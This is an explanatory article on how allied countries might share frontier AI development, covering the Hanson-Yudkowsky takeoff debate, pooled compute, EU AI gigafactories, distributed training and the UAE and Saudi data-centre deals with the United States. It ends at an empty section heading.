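# Allied coalitions and shared frontier AI development across several countries

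## What does it mean for a group of countries to hold the lead in AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, and they rely on chips, machinery, energy and money from many other countries. Researchers and governments have proposed various ways for several countries to build frontier AI together or share what its developers need. Some proposals would create a joint laboratory, while others would give a country only a supply of chips or access to a model built by someone else.

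Much of the interest in such schemes comes from the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful cognitive work that people do, though some definitions require more than others. That work includes AI research. If AI systems could do this research, each generation of systems could help build a better one, in a self-reinforcing process called an intelligence explosion. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

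In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) expect that a company, a country or a coalition of countries will at some point build AGI. They argue that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to do so could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources that would let it dominate the world completely. They do not treat this as certain, and say it depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts, and how far the project can manage without outsiders.

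### One project or the whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how AI might take off in blog posts in late 2008, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%. Towards the end, he concluded that their main disagreement was about "locality", meaning whether a takeoff would happen inside one project or across the world economy. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) calls the one-project extreme "local" and the whole-economy extreme "global".

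Yudkowsky used simple arithmetic to explain why most inventors do not get far ahead of the rest of the world. Suppose a team makes its own research 50% more productive. If it produces only 1% of the progress it uses and gets the rest from outside, its overall pace rises by about 0.5%. He used this reasoning to explain the case of Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer whose group built the mouse and an early hypertext system in the 1960s. Engelbart deliberately set out to use better tools to make better tools, but a project can compound only the improvements it makes itself, and he still bought his chips and electricity from other people.

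Yudkowsky argued that AI would be different because AI projects had such dissimilar designs that they could hardly share learned knowledge or code improvements, so each project would keep its own gains. Hanson thought this dissimilarity was a quirk of academic research, which rewards novelty. He argued that commercial developers adopt common standards and share material, and that if AI improves mainly by accumulating such material, the whole sector can grow very quickly without one project getting far ahead. In his view, a local takeoff, in which one project does get far ahead, would require many powerful design insights in quick succession. He considered even twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness, for a total gain of about a millionfold, nowhere near enough.

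Developments since then fit neither picture well. The leading developers use broadly similar designs, which is closer to what Hanson expected. But each trains its own models in private, with computing resources that few others can afford, and most don't share their best models.

In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, twenty-five countries race to build machines that can copy themselves, sharing some results and withholding others. A machine can make 25%, 50% or 99% of its own parts, so the ability develops gradually and no country gains a sudden military advantage. He then considers a different technology, simulated human researchers running at ten thousand times human speed. At that speed an hour is worth about a year of work, so a state that gets there one day before its rivals gains decades of research time. It could share the method, but it would have to trust that no partner was withholding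 a way to run ten times faster still. Any coalition at the frontier faces some version of this problem, even when its members are on good terms.

Hanson listed conditions that narrow the gap between the winner of a technological contest and everyone else, including information leaks, dependence on one another's inputs, and competitors owning shares in each other. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added binding agreements to divide the proceeds of a risky venture.

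**Bloc-level locality** is a takeoff whose lead and control stay within a group of cooperating countries, without passing to a single member or spreading across the world. The Engelbart arithmetic gives a rough idea of when this could happen. Say a country makes 20% of the progress it uses and belongs to a bloc that makes 80% of what the bloc uses. (These figures are only illustrative; actual national shares of computing power are very unequal, with the United States far ahead.) A 50% gain in research productivity speeds up the country by 10% if it keeps the gain to itself, and the bloc by 40% if all the members adopt it. Progress then compounds across the bloc, and a member that left would lose most of that compounding.

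A group of countries can share a lead only while its members need one another. Yudkowsky warned that races become less stable as automated systems take over their own supply chains, because a laboratory result can then become a working advantage before anyone else reacts. On that view, the most automated member would eventually be able to do without its partners. Hanson replied with his 1999 essay on "dreams of autarky", his name for futurists' habit of expecting too much self-sufficiency. He wrote that isolated groups do become more capable, but connected groups do too, and stay well ahead. The case for or against a shared lead depends heavily on which of them is right, and neither had direct evidence.

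### Five things that can sit in different countries

For a country, "having" advanced AI involves at least five separate possessions, which need not be in the same place.

*Chip supply* is the ability to design and make advanced chips, together with the machines and materials for making them. *Data centres* are the buildings that house, power and cool the chips. "Compute" refers both to the chips and data centres together and to the amount of calculation they perform. *Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run it. *Permission to use a model* usually means remote access, in which the user sends a request over a network to somebody else's computers and receives an answer without holding the weights. *Authority over development* is the power to decide what the next model will be, how to train and test it, and when to release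 it.

Governments can intervene in several of these through an export licence, which is official permission to send a controlled item to a foreign country or person, or to give them access to it.

An American firm might run its model in a data centre in Abu Dhabi, on chips made in Taiwan, while a hospital in London uses it over the network. Who could stop this?

- **The chips.** The manufacturer or the government of Taiwan could refuse to ship them. The United States could refuse an export licence, since its rules also reach chips made abroad with American technology. Countries that supply the factory's machines could hold those back, though this works slowly. Nearly all of this power comes before delivery. Chips already in the racks go on working, and a supplier can then withhold only replacements and support.
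- **The data centre.** The Emirati government could cut the electricity, close the building or seize the hardware. The firm could move the service to another country if it had spare capacity there, so the hospital might notice only a delay.
- **The weights.** The firm could decline to keep a copy in Abu Dhabi, and the American government could forbid it to send one. After that, the protection of the copy matters more than the law. If the firm alone holds the encryption keys, it can still shut the model down from a distance. If someone on the site extracts a readable copy, nobody in the United States can take it back.
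- **Permission to use.** The firm could close the hospital's account within minutes, and Washington could order it to do so; foreign access was the subject of an American order in June 2026. The British government could forbid the hospital to use the model. The hospital would be left with its own records and nothing that it could run.
- **Authority over development.** The firm's managers decide what the next version will do, within American law. The American government could also go further and take control of the firm. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the Hanson and Yudkowsky exchange, doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave a company with a decisive lead in private hands. Taiwan, the Emirates and Britain have no formal say at all.

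American actors can intervene directly at four of the five points, and at the data centre the firm can still withdraw its model. The Emirates hold the data centre's valuable hardware, while Britain can stop only its own use. All four countries take part in the same service, but counting only data centres, or only users, would give a very misleading idea of who controls it.

### Three kinds of coalition

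Agreements between countries differ in which of these five things they share. In a *supply coalition*, countries coordinate the chips, minerals, energy and data centres behind AI without building models together. The American-led Pax Silica agreements are an example. An *access agreement* lets one country use or test another's models. A *joint development project* is an organisation through which several governments fund, own and oversee the building of frontier AI.

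| | Supply coalition | Access agreement | Joint development project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Yes, members coordinate it | No | Often, as a contribution from members |
| Data centres | Yes, members coordinate them | No | Yes, for the project's own use |
| Model weights | No | Normally no, the owner keeps them | Yes, in ownership; copies may stay in one country |
| Permission to use | No | Yes, on the owner's terms | Yes, on terms the members agree |
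| Authority over development | No | No, though testers may give advice | Yes, in whatever measure the treaty sets |

Only a joint development project shares authority over development, and even then some members' share can be small. The main proposal in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is a US-led project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. The other members would have real influence over a relatively small number of decisions, while the United States would run the project day to day. Forethought argues that this arrangement is more feasible and less likely to become bureaucratic.

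A supply coalition can matter a great deal without sharing any models, because members can threaten to withhold what they make. This gives them leverage but not a vote, and the leverage may fade once a partner has stockpiled enough chips or learned to make its own. Carrying out the threat also hurts the country that made it.

### How a shared lead can be lost

A bloc can stop holding the lead in AI jointly even if the lead stays inside it, because control can shrink to a single member. The country that hosts the laboratory, holds the weights and employs the researchers may no longer need its partners' consent, even if they all remain members.

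MacAskill and Hadshar give a reason to think several governments would be safer than one. In what they call a very simplified model, each democratic leader has a 20% chance of authoritarian impulses, so a project under one leader runs a 20% risk of someone trying to turn it into an autocracy. If four leaders would all have to agree, the risk falls to 0.2 to the fourth power, or 0.16%. This assumes that the leaders' inclinations are independent, which is doubtful when political movements cross borders. It also assumes that each leader can block the others. If one member holds the weights and the data centres, the other three may be unable to block its leader, and the risk rises back towards 20%.

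Observers could judge whether a coalition still shares control by comparing when its members get new models. If the host's own agencies use the newest model for months while partners still have the previous one, and that delay grows with each release, shared control is shrinking. A clearer sign would be one member cutting off another's access and the rest being unable to reverse it.

Capability can also spread outside the bloc. Outsiders may steal the weights, hire away researchers, or work out the methods for themselves. MacAskill and Hadshar note that other countries could also threaten a leading state with war, or with the loss of essential chipmaking components, until it handed over its model. They think a multilateral project would be less exposed because it would have more military and economic power, would leave fewer potential adversaries outside, and could contain the whole semiconductor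 supply chain. Their list of eight likely members includes the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea for their place in that chain. Taiwan is missing, perhaps because the list is used to sort the results of an opinion survey that did not cover it. A bloc without Taiwan would, for now, still depend on an outsider for its most advanced chips.

A bloc's lead can be measured by how long it takes an outside model to match the bloc's best model on the same tests. If that time keeps getting shorter, the bloc is losing its lead, whatever its members have agreed among themselves. This measure can compare only models that outsiders can test. A bloc may keep its best system for internal use, and a government that had stolen one would have strong reason to do the same.

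Precautions against theft of the model weights can make it easier for the host to shut its partners out, and vice versa. Storing a copy in every member state would make it hard for the host to exclude anyone, but it would also give a thief more places to try. Keeping all the copies in one guarded building makes theft harder, but the partners then have to trust the host not to cut off their access.

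## How much could allies gain by pooling their computing power?

Most of the computing power that a coalition could pool is already in the United States. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI, estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters within its borders in May 2025, and China 15%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, from October 2026, uses customs records to track chips, and estimates that 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The two estimates use different methods, so the lower figures aren't evidence that either country's share has fallen.

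That leaves about 18% for everyone else. If the United States pooled its compute with every country except China, it would have only a quarter more than it has alone. A coalition of close allies would add less, since the 18% also covers the Gulf states, Malaysia and others. The smaller members would gain far more. A country with 1% of the world's compute would join a pool about ninety times the size of its own, though the membership terms would decide how much of it the country could use. Without the United States, the pool would be at most a quarter of the American total. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the European Union's share at 5% and still argues that such countries could build competitive models together. That claim depends on talent and data as well as chips.

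A chip's location also doesn't reliably show who controls it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and some of their chips are in allied countries. Many clusters also serve users elsewhere through cloud services, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The Chinese figures are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound, and Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI compute.

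The world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026). At that rate, a coalition with 18% of today's compute would have about 5% of next year's if its members bought no more chips. A coalition's share therefore depends much more on where companies build the next data centres than on the chips its members already have.

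### Why speed matters more than cheap electricity

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, presents a financial model of that choice. The model values the same hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Finland, the United Arab Emirates, India, South Korea and Australia.

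The model adds up cash flows over twelve years of operation and the business's estimated value afterwards, all discounted at about 6% a year. Costs include chips, construction, cooling, electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes. The model assumes the owner rents out each Nvidia GB200 chip at an initial price of $10 an hour, keeps the chips busy 70% of the time and replaces them every four years. The results average a case where the owner waits for a grid connection and one where gas turbines on the site supply electricity until the connection arrives.

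On these assumptions an American site is worth roughly $10 billion. The table gives the loss in value from various changes.

| Change to a 100 MW site in the United States | Loss in life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to buyers | $172 million |
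| Federal upfront tax deduction for equipment ends | $61 million |
| Hot climate, which makes cooling less efficient | $60 million |

Electricity is a small cost, at under 5% of the site's annual revenue in the model's baseline. Chips and other computing equipment make up around 70% of the initial investment and cost about the same everywhere, so cheap land or labour saves little. The site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity.

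Much of the one-year figure follows from the discount rate. At 6%, delaying $10 billion by one year reduces its present value by about $566 million, which is close to the model's estimate. The result therefore doesn't depend on precise estimates of building costs, but a company with cheaper capital would lose less by waiting. Rental income also doesn't capture what an AI developer loses when a rival trains a better model first and takes its customers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider that loss important, and for a frontier developer it could well exceed the lost rent.

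"Time to power" means the months between a project's approval and its first running chips. They estimate it at 22 months in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The ranking by value follows these times closely. The Emirates come first, 3.5% ahead of the United States in second, followed by Finland, Canada and India, with Germany last. A further year's delay would drop the United States to fifth, while finishing nine months sooner would put it first. India would rise to second if it built a year faster. The Emirates would fall to sixth if a long war in the Gulf caused a year's delay, more expensive construction and high insurance premiums.

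This order deserves some caution because it changes so easily. The timelines also rest partly on judgement. For the United States, the researchers could use twenty large projects with known dates, but for the Indian grid they relied mainly on two, and they report only moderate-to-low confidence outside the United States. They also leave out early permitting and site selection, which may differ a good deal between countries.

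The model also assumes that a data centre earns the same revenue everywhere. When the researchers checked cloud prices, most countries fell within a 10% band, but South Korean prices were 23% higher. A 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to a site's value, more than twice the Emirates' advantage over the United States. So South Korea could be a much better location than its rank suggests, if those prices last and apply to training as well as everyday use.

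### What a compute coalition would share

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a loose network of democracies with no formal international structure. Members would pool four things, but they would not be asked to put their chips into one machine or own models jointly.

- **Sites.** Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has cool weather and renewable energy, and Australia has sun. Using all of them would also make the network harder to disable.
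- **Political tolerance.** Opposition to data centres is growing in American states, and voters may accept them more readily if no one country has to host most of the construction.
- **Electricity.** China generates nearly two and a half times as much as the United States. American allies and India together would bring the total to almost three times the American figure.
- **Capital.** Pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and stock markets in allied countries could help to pay for construction that will cost trillions of dollars.

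To make this supply coalition work, members would speed up the screening of one another's investments, recognise one another's safety tests and agree on rules for reporting incidents. They would invest together in critical minerals, where China dominates processing. The United States could also give members preferential access to chips through its export rules.

The electricity comparison overstates the gain because total generation includes power that homes and factories already use, and a surplus in Quebec or Queensland cannot run a data centre in Virginia. The gain depends on how much spare power each member can deliver to a site, and how soon. The need is large but within the members' means. Epoch AI expects the world's AI data centres to draw more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. Constant demand of 100 gigawatts would use about 880 terawatt-hours a year, or a fifth of present American generation.

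Whether a new allied site adds compute or just moves it depends on whether electricity or chips are scarcer. A site in Finland with spare power adds compute if chips are sitting in warehouses waiting for a grid connection. But if factories cannot make enough chips, the Finnish site takes chips that would have gone to Texas, and the coalition's total stays the same. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that power was his company's bigger problem, which supports the case for pooling for now. But chip supply could easily become the tighter limit again, and members would then compete for the same shipments.

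Phillips-Robins and colleagues also suggest that hosts could gain leverage like that of OPEC, the oil producers' group, since losing even a single-digit share of world compute would matter if a government could credibly threaten to shut it down. The comparison is limited because an American company will often own the chips and the model in an allied data centre, whereas an oil exporter usually owns its oil. A host that closed the site would hurt that company, but it would also lose tax revenue, local service and probably the next investment. The threat is more believable when several hosts act together, and most useful before the companies have spare capacity elsewhere.

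### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union is trying to build shared computing power, and its progress shows how hard it is for many governments to move quickly together. It first promised up to five "AI gigafactories" of around 100,000 advanced chips each. In June 2025, it received 76 expressions of interest, and the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, took delivery of its first chips. By December, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, Abilene was running an estimated 100,000 chips, while the European Commission had yet to invite formal proposals.

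The call for bids to build AI gigafactories opened on 30 July 2026 and raised their number to seven. EuroHPC, the body through which European countries buy supercomputers together, will choose the consortia, and it and 18 member states will buy computing time from them. A consortium may spread one gigafactory over several countries (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). The Commission hopes for €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private investment, but most of the public share must come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. Only about €1 billion was committed at the launch (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, 2026).

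Bids for the EU's AI gigafactories were due on 12 November, but three weeks before that date nobody had submitted one, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). That is weak evidence of poor interest, because bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days. The extensions are stronger evidence. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now sets deadlines of 3 December 2026 for the larger sites and 4 February 2027 for medium-sized sites, the latter to let governments finish their budget procedures. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports a further extension to 30 December for the larger sites. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the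 responsible commissioner, called the delay very regrettable and hoped that projects could start within a year.

Nvidia sells its GB300 chips in cabinets of 72 that draw about 140 kilowatts each. A site with 100,000 chips needs 1,389 cabinets, which draw about 194 megawatts. A similar number of slightly older chips at Abilene draws a little over 200 megawatts, so the estimate is about right. Cooling and other overheads might add 15%.

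Five such sites would draw about 1 gigawatt for their chips, and seven about 1.4 gigawatts, although the medium-sized ones may well be smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in the United States, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts in September 2026. The original European plan would therefore have had roughly the same capacity as one site that an American company already runs.

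EuroHPC expects the gigafactories to begin operating within 18 months of selection, which means the second half of 2028 if the remaining dates hold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading AI clusters has doubled every nine months. If that continued, the leading cluster in September 2028 would be about six times as powerful as the leading cluster two years earlier.

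Scaled up to 194 megawatts, the Carnegie model's estimate of the cost of a one-year delay is a little over $1 billion. The EU contributes at most €1 billion to a site in the larger class. The estimate is based on American conditions and measures commercial value, while the gigafactories are also meant to serve universities and small firms. Even so, a year lost in preparation could cancel most of the grant's value to an investor.

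The hardware will still come largely from abroad. The Commission signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that consortia could get the hardware they need. European ownership of the buildings would protect users from some kinds of pressure, such as a foreign cloud company closing their accounts, but the next generation of chips would remain subject to American export rules.

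### Can scattered sites train one model?

Adding up the gigafactories' power assumes that they could work on the same model. Inside a data centre, thousands of chips train a model together by repeating a short cycle. Each group of chips processes different text, calculates how the model's weights should change, and averages its result with those of the other groups before the next step. Cables within the building carry these results very quickly.

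Suppose five sites each hold a full copy of a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes per weight. One copy is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and takes 160 seconds to cross a link of 100 gigabits per second. If a training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange results after every step, the chips are idle 94% of the time. If the sites exchange results only every 500 steps, they compute for 5,000 seconds and then wait 160, an overhead of about 3%. Averaging between five sites requires somewhat more traffic than one copy each way, so the overhead would be nearer 5%. Faster links would reduce it, and a coalition able to spend billions on chips could afford them.

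The harder problem is that the copies diverge, because each site trains its own version on its own data for 500 steps. The average of five different versions may be worse than a model that learned from all the data at once. Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a remedy in *DiLoCo* (2023), which replaces the plain average with a second calculation that combines the accumulated changes. A model trained on eight groups of chips that exchanged results every 500 steps did as well as one trained with exchanges after every step. The models tested had at most 400 million weights, but later work at Google extended the method to 10 billion and found that it still worked well as models grew.

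In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines spread over three continents. The run processed a trillion tokens (word fragments) and needed about 6 × 10²² calculations. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, are more than 300 times higher. Based on these experiments, several large sites could probably train one model together at a tolerable cost. It is still unclear how much quality a frontier model trained this way would lose, and a government would take a considerable risk by using a multi-billion-euro run to find out.

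Pooling would also create practical difficulties. At each exchange, the fast sites have to wait for the slowest one, so a power cut in one country can delay the others. Using different chips in different countries lengthens the wait, unless the organisers give the slower sites less work. Every site also needs a complete copy of the weights, which adds to the risk of theft.

Some kinds of training are easier to divide among sites. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Distant sites can generate the attempts and send back short pieces of text, while one central site updates the weights and sends out a new copy from time to time. Scattered sites become more useful as developers put more of their compute into this kind of training.

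Running a finished model is easier still, because the sites hardly need to communicate. The 2-terabyte model in the example fits in the memory of a single 72-chip cabinet, so each gigafactory could run over a thousand copies. A user's question is a few kilobytes of text, and one cabinet can answer it without exchanging data with the others. If a site in Spain failed, one in Germany could take over as many of its users as it had capacity for. A network of allied data centres could therefore run a model reliably long before it could train a frontier model. It would still need each new version from whoever trained it, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that a local copy soon falls behind without the provider's updates.

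## What do the Gulf data-centre deals give each side?

American AI developers need sites, electricity and money, and the governments of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar can offer all three. Since 2025 these governments have been trading them for American chips. The UAE's deal, which has gone furthest, would put one of the world's largest AI data centres in a partner country that is within range of Iranian missiles.

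### The bargain of May 2025

President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled plans for a shared AI campus during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would cover ten square miles and have 5 gigawatts of capacity, and American companies could use it to serve people within 2,000 miles, nearly half the world's population. The Emirati company G42 would build the campus and operate it with American partners. The two governments would reserve the computing capacity for "hyperscalers", the giant American cloud companies, and other approved cloud providers, and would tighten identity checks on customers.

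The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, puts its cost at $30 billion. Reuters also reported that, in return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* also describes the investment as part of the deal. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the company's interests are hard to separate from the state's.

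The UAE has plenty of energy but does not have 5 gigawatts of spare electricity. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) puts the country's electricity consumption in 2025 at about 173 terawatt-hours, including 3 for data centres. At full load, Stargate UAE would use almost 9 terawatt-hours a year and the whole 5-gigawatt campus 44, a quarter of what the country uses now. State-backed companies are building a solar and battery project that should supply 1 gigawatt around the clock from 2027, and a 1-gigawatt gas plant for data centres. Even together, these would supply less than half of the power the campus needs. The National argues that the UAE's real advantage is coordination, because state bodies plan the power plants, the transmission lines and much of the demand together.

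The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were probably not yet running at the start of November 2026. The head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund, had promised them for the third quarter of the year (The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025)). In August an executive of Khazna, the G42 company building the site, said that workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and were installing equipment, and that customers would get the capacity in 2026 (Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026)). On 27 October The National reported that the 200 megawatts were still due in 2026 and that their progress was unclear.

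Epoch AI expected the two buildings to be operating in December 2026, with computing power equal to 253,000 Nvidia H100s. That would be about 1.5% of Stanford's count of the world total. Epoch AI based its forecast on the state of construction in November 2025, before the war with Iran, so further delay would not be surprising.

OpenAI's models already run on chips in the UAE, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026). This doesn't show that Stargate UAE has opened, because the chips could be in another data centre, and Khazna alone operates 30 others.

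### The American rule of July 2026

For the first year, the UAE obtained its chips through individual export licences. In November 2025 the American government allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, or the equivalent. In Nvidia's 72-chip cabinets, 35,000 chips would draw about 68 megawatts, a third of the capacity of Stargate UAE's first two buildings. American companies building in the UAE also needed licences and waited months for them, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), a Russian-language summary of American reporting.

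The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, changed this with a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). BIS sorts countries into groups that determine what they may receive without an individual licence. It moved the UAE out of two groups of countries that raise concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons, and into Country Group A:5, alongside close American allies.

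Although the UAE is in that group, BIS still requires a licence for advanced AI chips sent there unless the recipient is on an approved list. Companies in other A:5 countries can generally import the chips without a licence, because BIS enforces its requirement only for less trusted destinations and for companies with parents in countries such as China.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence? | End date |
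|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | None |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | 6 April 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | No, but BIS intends to review licence applications favourably | Not applicable |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | No, but they may ask BIS to add them to the list | Not applicable |

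BIS set no limit on how many chips approved recipients may buy. Other export controls, such as those on dangerous uses, still apply to them.

In its explanation of the rule, BIS writes that G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, but it doesn't define the phrase. Under the binding list, which omits this condition, the approval ends on that date unless BIS gives notice. June Park, a political economist interviewed by the business news service EnterpriseAM, points out that becoming a US company could mean moving headquarters, accepting an American parent or changing the shareholders. She expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the approval without restructuring the companies. If they have to apply, the Secretary of Commerce will decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security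 adviser.

The deadline gives the American government something to bargain with in early 2027. Even the approvals without an end date are less secure than they look. BIS issued the rule without public consultation and put it into force four days before publishing it, and a later administration could probably withdraw it about as fast.

BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's military cooperation, including its help in the war with Iran, and its controls against smuggling. Besides gaining chips, the UAE can more easily obtain various military items for its armed forces, and Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) notes that the rule removes some mandatory filings with the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States.

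### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia pursues AI mainly through Humain, a company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Its commitments include a $5 billion project with Amazon and a 500-megawatt site with Elon Musk's xAI. Some contracts now moving into construction are far smaller. EnterpriseAM's *Humain’s buildout picks up an Egyptian-Indian crew* (2026) describes a Riyadh data centre whose first phase will supply 16.2 megawatts to its computers and take 16 months to build.

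Humain still depends on a licence that the American government can revoke. The 35,000 chips approved in 2025 would use about 1% of its planned 6 gigawatts. Park suggests that the UAE has better access partly because it has closer defence ties with the United States and American officials can see more of how it enforces export controls. She finds no clear sign that Washington preferred the UAE for having weaker ties to China.

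Qatar, like the UAE, belongs to Pax Silica, but it matters more as an investor than as a host. Its sovereign fund, QIA, has invested in Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. No Gulf investor owns as much as 5% of the company, according to EnterpriseAM.

### The strikes and the plan to disperse the campus

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces in response. In March, Iran damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon said in September that it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of its Emirati zones. Khazna said its data centres kept running throughout.

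Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck the Bahrain site because it helped provide intelligence to the American military. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had come under attack. A deal between the United States and Iran in June didn't remove the threat. In October, a former commander of the Guards warned that data centres across the region could become targets if fighting resumed.

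Reuters reported on 11 September that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus. Four of its sources expected a network of data centres across the country instead of one 5-gigawatt site. Officials were considering underground buildings, air defences, and backup power and cooling, and might store the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. Construction of the first phase would continue with some added protection. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details.

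G42's reply doesn't contradict the story, because the sources also expected the first phase to go ahead and the company did not deny a redesign. The sources, all anonymous, included an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to approval or what it would cost.

Spreading the data centres across many sites would make each gigawatt more expensive, because every site needs its own grid connection, generators and cooling. It would also complicate the training of large models. But the governments presented the campus mainly as a way to serve customers in the region, which scattered sites can do well. The UAE could therefore scatter its data centres and still do most of what it promised.

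### What the host controls and what Washington controls

Stargate UAE divides the five possessions needed for advanced AI very unevenly.

| | The UAE | The United States and its companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Its stock of delivered chips | New deliveries, replacements and the list of approved buyers |
| Data centres | Land, electricity, buildings and physical access | Which tenants may bring in chips, and whether American firms stay |
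| Model weights | The sites where copies run | Whether developers may send copies, and normally the encryption keys |
| Permission to use a model | Rules for use inside the country | Foreign customers' access to American models |
| Authority over development | Only over models that Emirati organisations train themselves | American developers and the law that governs them |

A cut in chip deliveries would affect the UAE slowly, since chips last about four years under the assumption used in the Carnegie model. Withdrawing an AI model would hurt much sooner, because customers who had built their work around it would need a replacement even if the data centre still had power.

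The Emirati government's largest gain was in chip supply. The framework of May 2025 reserved the campus's capacity for American hyperscalers and approved providers, which would rent computing power to everyone else. An approval in November 2025 let G42 buy a limited number of chips for itself. Since July 2026, government agencies and, for now, G42 have been able to import chips without a licence or a limit on quantity. They can use these chips to train models, or to run models that anyone can download, without needing an American company's agreement.

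Some *model weights* are already in the UAE, because a model can run on a chip in Abu Dhabi only if its weights are in that machine's memory. OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with Abu Dhabi's government, the state oil company ADNOC and other Emirati organisations, and its models will run in the country for them. The government's first pilot helps officials check food-import applications. The agreements let the UAE use the models extensively but give it no say in what OpenAI builds next.

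Abu Dhabi has bought small stakes in the companies that do have this authority. Its investment firm MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and co-led a $30 billion funding round at Anthropic in February 2026. Managers will listen to an investor of that size, but that is very different from a government having a vote in a joint development project.

### Speed, capital and China

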